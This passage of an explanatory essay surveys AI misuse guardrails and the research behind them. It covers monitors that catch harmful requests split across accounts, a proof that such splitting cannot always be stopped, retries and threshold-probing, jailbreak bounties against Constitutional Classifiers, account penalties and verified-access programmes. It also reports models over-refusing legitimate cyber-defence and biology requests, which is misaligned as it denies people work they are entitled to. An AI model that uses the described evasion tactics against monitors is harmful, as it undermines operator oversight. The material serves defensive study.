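Both benchmarks assume that the monitor can connect one person's requests, but that assumption can fail in practice. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers targeted thirty victims and split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

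Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to do this automatically while requests were still coming in. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion. The system then uses embeddings to group the request with similar ones from any account. If a group collects enough suspicious requests from separate sessions, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

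In tests where harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, this monitor caught between 81% and 87% of split-up campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, and each wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

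Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, which matters because real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The monitor also helped against rephrasing, because people who look for a wording that passes tend to reuse variants of it across accounts.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and assumed that the operator doesn't know who sent each request. They trained an encoder, a model that turns text into embeddings, on parts of thousands of harmful goals. It learned to give parts of the same goal similar embeddings even when their subjects seem unrelated. TwinGate blocks a request if its embedding is close to an earlier request's. If a second encoder finds that the request is nearly the same as an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier verdict. It caught more than 76% of split requests and wrongly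 blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless ones.

Those figures depend on what the harmless users asked. Sun and colleagues took their harmless requests from general collections of instructions on subjects such as coding and writing, so few would have closely matched part of a harmful goal. The hardest case for a monitor is a harmless person who asks for exactly the same part as an attacker.

### When nobody can tell who combines the answers

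Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* and prove that some traffic is consistent with both harmful and harmless use. The study's lead researcher also led the earlier work on TwinGate.

Suppose three accounts each send one of the three parts from the earlier example. The accounts could belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers who never meet. The words, times and account details are identical in both cases, so any monitor has to make the same decisions in both. If it refuses the third part, it prevents harm in the first case but wrongly refuses a stranger in the second.

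Neither more computing power nor a perfect understanding of what each request provides can remove this limit. Checking the model's answers doesn't reveal who will combine them either, because the same requests lead to the same answers in both worlds.

The operator can still stop some misuse by refusing requests that might belong to it. Suppose each user tries once and nothing visible separates attackers from harmless people who want the same part. Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible success rate for misuse is then

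$$S_1 = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right),$$

where $B$ is the expected number of harmless requests the guardrail refuses and $D$ is the number it would have to refuse to stop all misuse. If ten harmless people ask for the third part alongside one attacker, and the other parts are at least as popular, $D$ is 10. Refusing all eleven requests half the time stops half of the misuse and wrongly refuses five harmless people on average.

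Account histories can help a guardrail recognise a harmful request that has been split up. In one simulation, the attacker always used new accounts, while harmless people who wanted the same parts used a stable, recognisable group of accounts. The guardrail could then stop all misuse while refusing 0.8% of harmless requests for those parts. When harmless people also used new accounts, the guardrail had to refuse 17.5% of their requests for those parts to stop all misuse.

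Retries take most of this advantage away. To stop someone who is willing to try $R$ times, the guardrail has to refuse all $R$ attempts, and harmless people whom it mistakes for attackers will retry too. If it refuses a share $\beta$ of harmless requests, the lowest possible success rate becomes

$$S_R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the share of harmless requests the guardrail would have to refuse to stop all misuse if nobody retried. With $d$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 1%, misuse succeeds 80% of the time with one attempt, 90% with two and 96% with five. As the number of attempts grows, no policy within these assumptions can keep both wrongful refusals and successful misuse low.

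This conclusion depends partly on how one counts wrongful refusals. If a harmless person counts as wrongly refused only when every attempt fails, the number of attempts no longer affects the trade-off. But that method ignores refusals that come before a successful attempt, even if the person had to spend time rewording the request.

Users also learn more from the guardrail's decisions than the operator does. A user whose request is approved learns what passes, but the operator can't tell from a refusal whether the guardrail stopped an attacker or a harmless person. In another simulation, a program that adapted based only on whether the guardrail allowed or blocked its requests succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

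### Ten policies under two caps

Sun and colleagues tested these limits on 91 programming tasks with 365 parts in total. They added 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts and a large set of unrelated ordinary requests. A policy could refuse at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

The comparison covered ten policies: no defence, eight that an operator could use in practice, and one with perfect information about which part each request provided. The table shows results for selected policies when users couldn't retry. The two versions of the policy with perfect information differ only in how they keep records. The last row is an idealised reference outside the ten.

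| Policy | Misuse that succeeds | Harmless requests for the same parts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best usable policy within both caps | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Usable policy that stopped the most misuse | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of parts, one record for everyone | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of parts, one record per visible user | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

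None of the ten policies both stopped misuse reliably and stayed within the caps. At the settings chosen to meet both caps, the adapted versions of TwinGate and of the monitor that groups requests across accounts blocked no misuse. With only the 1% cap applied, TwinGate refused 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. On a second set of tasks, new to the defences, at least 99% of misuse succeeded on the first attempt under every policy that met both caps, and all of it succeeded when two attempts were allowed.

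A separate check showed that the benchmark can detect a defence that works. Two simple policies held average misuse to about 9% and 0% on the first attempt while staying within the 1% cap, but a single retry raised both figures to about 99%.

The test deliberately included many harmless people who wanted the same parts, which made splitting harder to catch. With only one harmless request for each harmful one, the best policy within the caps held misuse to 40% on the first attempt, but this rose to 84% with five attempts. Splitting should therefore be easier to catch when the parts are so specialised that hardly anybody else asks for them. Public data doesn't show how often that is true, or how often people pool answers from several accounts.

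### Assumptions that would change the result

The limit applies only if the operator can't connect a person's accounts. If the operator could reliably identify users, the monitor could keep one record per person and refuse the third part only to someone who already had the first two answers. People could still pool their answers with friends. The limit also weakens if new accounts or repeated attempts become expensive, because the proof assumes that users can have unlimited numbers of both.

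An operator could also get information that isn't in the requests, such as a trustworthy report of what the answers were used for. Or it could control how the answers are used, for example by letting the model run code only inside a closed environment with restricted tools.

Pramod and colleagues' monitors had some of this information because they could see an agent combine the parts and act on them. OpenAI could not see that step when the Russian-speaking malware developer asked ChatGPT for separate components, apparently to assemble them elsewhere.

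## What makes repeated attempts costly, and for whom?

Repeated attempts become a burden when they take time, put an account at risk or require proof of identity. An operator can impose any of these burdens without changing the guardrail's threshold, and doing so would also weaken the limit that Sun and colleagues proved for split requests. But honest users often have more to lose than attackers, so the same measure can drive them away first.

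### When another try is worthwhile

Suppose an answer is worth $v$ to a user and the next try has a chance $q$ of passing. Each try takes effort $c$, and each refusal brings a chance $s$ of losing an account worth $L$. Another try is worthwhile if

$$q v > c + (1-q)\, s L.$$

Without penalties, a user with $v = 1$, $q = 0.05$ and $c = 0.01$ keeps trying, because the expected gain of 0.05 is more than the effort. If one refusal in 50 leads to a ban, the right-hand side rises to about 0.067 for a user whose account holds years of work and is worth 3, so they stop. A user with a disposable account worth 0.1 continues, because the right-hand side rises only to about 0.012. The risk of a ban would deter this second user only if the account were worth more than about 2.1.

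Requiring extra effort has a similar problem. In the earlier example, an attacker would put in up to 3 units of effort and a harmless user at most 0.5, so any uniform requirement that stops the attacker also stops the harmless user. To stop only the attacker, an operator needs a measure that burdens attackers more than harmless users.

### How much effort a strong classifier takes to beat

Anthropic has measured this effort by inviting people to break its Constitutional Classifiers. These guardrails are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first test, participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single approach that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 183 active participants over two months.

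Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the total effort was about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No participant got all ten answers, even with only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, the best participant got six. But this prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

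In February 2025, Anthropic opened an eight-question demonstration to the public for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, which is roughly one success for every 925 hours of collective effort. One of the four had found what Anthropic considered a universal approach, which worked across all the questions.

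Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than real misuse in one important way, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so any method participants found kept working.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the 2025 design with three newer ones. They counted an approach as exposing a serious flaw if it got more than five of eight forbidden answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

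| Version | Testers' queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version of the system without finding a universal jailbreak. That version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. Anthropic made the guardrail both harder to beat and less of a burden on honest users, so the two goals don't always conflict.

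The evidence for the final version is weaker than it looks in the table. If serious flaws turned up at the same rate as in the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would reveal about 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The result also depends on who does the testing. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal approach against the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

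Discovery times also varied. Testers reported an average of 27 hours for each of four universal approaches against the 2025 design, and 100 hours for the only one against its first successor. But people can share what they find. If 1,000 people use an approach that took 100 hours to discover, that works out to six minutes of discovery time per person. The effort of discovery therefore protects a guardrail mainly until somebody publishes an approach, and after that the operator has to fix the flaw quickly.

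Users who get through also tend to receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues used a difficult science test to assess two ways of getting past the older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This loss adds to the burden of manipulation, though the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

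All of these testers had permission to attack the system. The hours they spent show how high $c$ can be, but a real attacker also risks losing an account.

### Counting, slowing and suspending

The simplest account penalty is to close an account after a set number of refusals. If the limit is five, the user from the earlier calculation, who needed 20 tries for a 64% chance of an answer, would need four accounts. How well the limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account. OpenAI tries to make this harder by banning an offender's other accounts and looking for new ones.

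OpenAI's penalties for developers who build apps on its models increase in stages. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Attackers learn from the warning that OpenAI has noticed them, but an honest company also gets time to find the customer responsible.

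A developer can send OpenAI a stable code that identifies each customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that without these codes, suspicious activity can temporarily cut off the developer's entire organisation. One persistent attacker could then cause many other customers to lose access. With the codes, OpenAI may suspend only the customer linked to the activity, after human review and warnings.

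An operator can also delay replies, as OpenAI may do while it runs more checks. A 30-second delay would add half an hour to 60 tries, which would annoy many people enough to stop. The same delay would barely hinder a program that uses many accounts at once.

A delay on a single request also helps the user locate the threshold. If the guardrail runs an extra check on requests that score between 0.10 and 0.20 and refuses anything higher, a user who gets a slow answer learns that the request was acceptable but close to the threshold. In June 2026, OpenAI had a rule that revealed less. If an account had many recent flags, extra checks could run on every request it sent to certain models, whatever the subject, and new flags extended the period of extra checks. Users could then infer little about their latest request from a slow reply, but a biologist whose account had been flagged also had to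 wait for help with unrelated tasks, such as writing a shopping list.

OpenAI's help pages stopped describing that rule within weeks. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* mentioned only checks on individual requests. OpenAI had already announced in *Cyber Safety*, a page about an earlier model, that it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases. This change is gentler on honest users, but it removes some of the added penalty for persistent ones.

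Suspension is the harshest of these penalties. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. These bans cover every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so most may be unrelated to refusals.

About 11% of the appeals succeeded, but this is weak evidence of how many bans were mistaken, because users filed only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Someone with a disposable account has no reason to appeal, and an honest user may switch to another company's chatbot instead.

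### Penalties that arrive late

A ban that immediately follows a request shows the user which request caused it. An operator can hide this by delaying the ban. Suppose a user sends 40 different requests in a week, one of them triggers a ban, and the operator enforces all bans on Sunday. Any of the 40 could have caused it. The user could open a new account, send half of the requests again and see whether that account is banned the next Sunday. Narrowing the list to one request this way takes up to six more weeks, and the user loses an account each time a ban follows.

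Delaying a penalty hides only the penalty, though. If the guardrail refuses the request immediately, the user still learns how it was classified. Delayed enforcement hides the most when the guardrail answers the request, or when a ban depends on a running count that users can't see. But if the guardrail answers, the attacker keeps the answer, so that approach is unsuitable where a single answer could do serious damage.

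Honest users lose information as well. Someone who asks about cleaning products on Tuesday and loses their account on Sunday may not know what to avoid next time or what to write in an appeal. As with silent blocking, attackers who expect the measure will cope with it better than people who don't. OpenAI, by contrast, warns developers before penalizing them.

### Why honest users look suspicious

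Suppose a guardrail refuses 100,000 users, 100 of whom intend harm. The operator has a rule that flags 90% of the harmful users and 2% of the honest ones. It flags 90 harmful users and 1,998 honest ones, so only about 4% of its flags are right. If the operator suspended every flagged user, it would punish about 22 honest people for each harmful one. For half of the flags to be right, the rule could flag only 90 honest users, or 0.09% of them.

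How much it helps to wait for a second flag depends on whether the two flags are independent. If they were, waiting would leave 81 harmful users and about 40 honest ones, so two thirds of the remaining flags would be right. But people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. If all 1,998 honest users were flagged because of their jobs, they would all be flagged again, and the share of correct flags would stay at about 4%.

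In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) show how easily this could happen. They work at Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates training data. They studied 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The chatbots refused 12.2% of the requests, even though every request came from a defender.

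The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The rate also depended on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none of those about reading log files.

The model refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defender's role, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and tried again, the rate fell to 13.7%. Refusals are partly random, which may explain some of the drop. But a model might also reasonably distrust such claims, because attackers make them too.

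Attack-related words may not fully explain the refusals. Judging by the figures, only about 5% of the requests contained such words, and those requests may have differed from the rest in other ways. Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning, as captured by its embedding, predicted refusals much better than particular words did. Refused requests also clustered together. On average, 33% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request had also been refused, compared with 12% for answered requests.

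This clustering makes account penalties risky for defenders. A student who sent 50 requests would get about six refusals at the average rate, or about 17 if the work was mainly on malicious software. A rule that closes accounts after five refusals would lock many of these students out during an attack.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%, but all three models were released in 2024, so the exact percentages are out of date. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they counted vague answers as well as outright refusals. Newer guardrails may wrongly refuse fewer of these requests, but defenders will still need to ask about attacks.

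### Where to send the reviewers

Enough human reviewers could clear many honest users. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the 2,088 flags in the example would take 348 hours. If reviewers had time for only one case in ten and picked at random, they would find about nine of the 90 harmful users.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, suggest using Stackelberg security games to decide where scarce checks should go. A defender commits to a plan for protecting several targets, which may involve chance. An attacker observes the plan and then picks the best target. If $r_t$ is the probability that the defender checks target $t$, the attacker's expected gain is

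$$U(t) = r_t\, U^{c}(t) + (1 - r_t)\, U^{u}(t),$$

where $U^{c}(t)$ is the gain if the target is covered by a check and $U^{u}(t)$ the gain if it is uncovered.

For example, suppose an operator can review either its biology flags or its cybersecurity flags each day, but not both. An attacker gains 10 from unreviewed misuse in biology, 5 from unreviewed misuse in cybersecurity, and nothing from misuse that is reviewed.

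| Review plan | Gain in biology | Gain in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Always review biology | 0 | 5 |
| Pick either with equal chance | 5 | 2.5 |
| Pick biology two times in three | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The attacker goes wherever the gain is larger, so the first two plans both allow a gain of 5. The third reduces it to 3.3 because it makes both subjects equally good targets. Reviewers have to choose each day's subject at random. If they covered biology two days in three on a fixed timetable, an attacker who learned the timetable would wait for the third day and gain 10.

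Attackers don't usually know an operator's exact plan. As a precaution, Kim and colleagues assume that they do, since a plan that works against a fully informed attacker should also work if only some of it leaks. US air marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used game-theory models of this kind to plan patrols.

For AI, however, the idea is still a proposal. Kim and colleagues discuss using it for checks on training data, model tests and the choice of models for different tasks, but report no experiments. Using it to review refused users would extend it further, and the operator would have to put numbers on rare disasters and infer attackers' preferences from limited records. The basic game also leaves out honest users. If most biology flags come from students, an operator who reviews biology two days in three will mostly be reading students' conversations.

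### Access for people who can prove who they are

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, argues that a system should receive authorisation as a separate signal instead of relying on a sentence in the prompt. Verified access provides that signal by having users prove who they are once, after which the company loosens the guardrail for their account. Anyone can type that they work in security, but a real professional can prove it with much less effort than an impostor. In the earlier example, proof that took 0.3 units of effort for the harmless user and 4 for the attacker would separate them, which no uniform effort requirement could do.

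OpenAI and Anthropic both now run such programmes for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and added its two tiers in August. Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response |
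| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's security |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing, with fewer refusals on more models and access to specialised ones |

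Higher access tiers require more proof. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, must also show evidence such as a security certificate and the testers' qualifications or published work, and its members must have passed background checks. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access with the US government and limits it to 25 users per organisation.

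OpenAI focuses particularly on stolen accounts. It says individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key, and can lose access if they remove the key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes a government ID. These requirements make sense because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. It is also worth more to its owner, who therefore has more to lose from suspension.

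A rejected applicant learns very little. OpenAI's support staff, for example, can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, so twenty applications would take more than four months. Someone could reword a request twenty times in an hour.

Approval doesn't remove the guardrail. Anthropic warns approved users that their permitted work may still be blocked, and approval doesn't change its biology safeguards. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless an organisation has Daybreak Red. An individual with Daybreak Blue therefore has to choose between OpenAI's strongest general model and an older one that refuses less.

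The checks also can't show what an approved person will do next. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the company doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

### Objections to identity checks

Some users don't want to hand over a passport to use a chatbot, as TechRadar reported when Anthropic introduced its identity checks. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it doesn't train models on the data or use it for marketing. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic consults them only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

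That addresses the worry about training better than the worry about theft. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page gives no fixed period for deleting the data. It also cites a US Government Accountability Office warning about concentrating so much identity data with vendors. Professionals have a second privacy problem, because the conversations Anthropic retains could describe weaknesses in their employers' systems. Anthropic is developing a way for eligible organisations to store this data in cloud systems they control, but it isn't yet generally available.

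Delay matters most to people who are already under attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but Red Team Access currently takes longer because of high demand. A student in the middle of the cyber-defence competition couldn't wait that long. Security teams can apply before they need access, and Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier in the meantime if they qualify for it, but this doesn't help someone who discovers only during an emergency that the guardrail blocks their work. Mistakes can cause delays too. OpenAI had to remove access from some Daybreak Blue users after an error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

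The fairness objection is harder to answer, because verification tends to be easiest for people at established organisations. Individuals can't apply for either company's higher tiers, Anthropic's free users can't apply at all, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company also considers whether someone could force an applicant to share their access, and the applicant's legal environment, which an honest defender can't change.

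The companies mainly reply that most people don't need these programmes. Anthropic's ordinary models will still review code and help fix known flaws. Anthropic also accepts small testing firms without well-known accreditations if they have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers, describe their services publicly and can document recent work.

Independent researchers have fewer options. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biologist who pays for OpenAI's Pro plan complains that the guardrail blocks half of their work and asks why individuals can't apply for biology access when ID and background checks exist. OpenAI offers that access to researchers at approved organisations. An employer can confirm what a biologist is working on and supervise it, and a researcher without such an employer can't replace that by showing ID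 or paying more.
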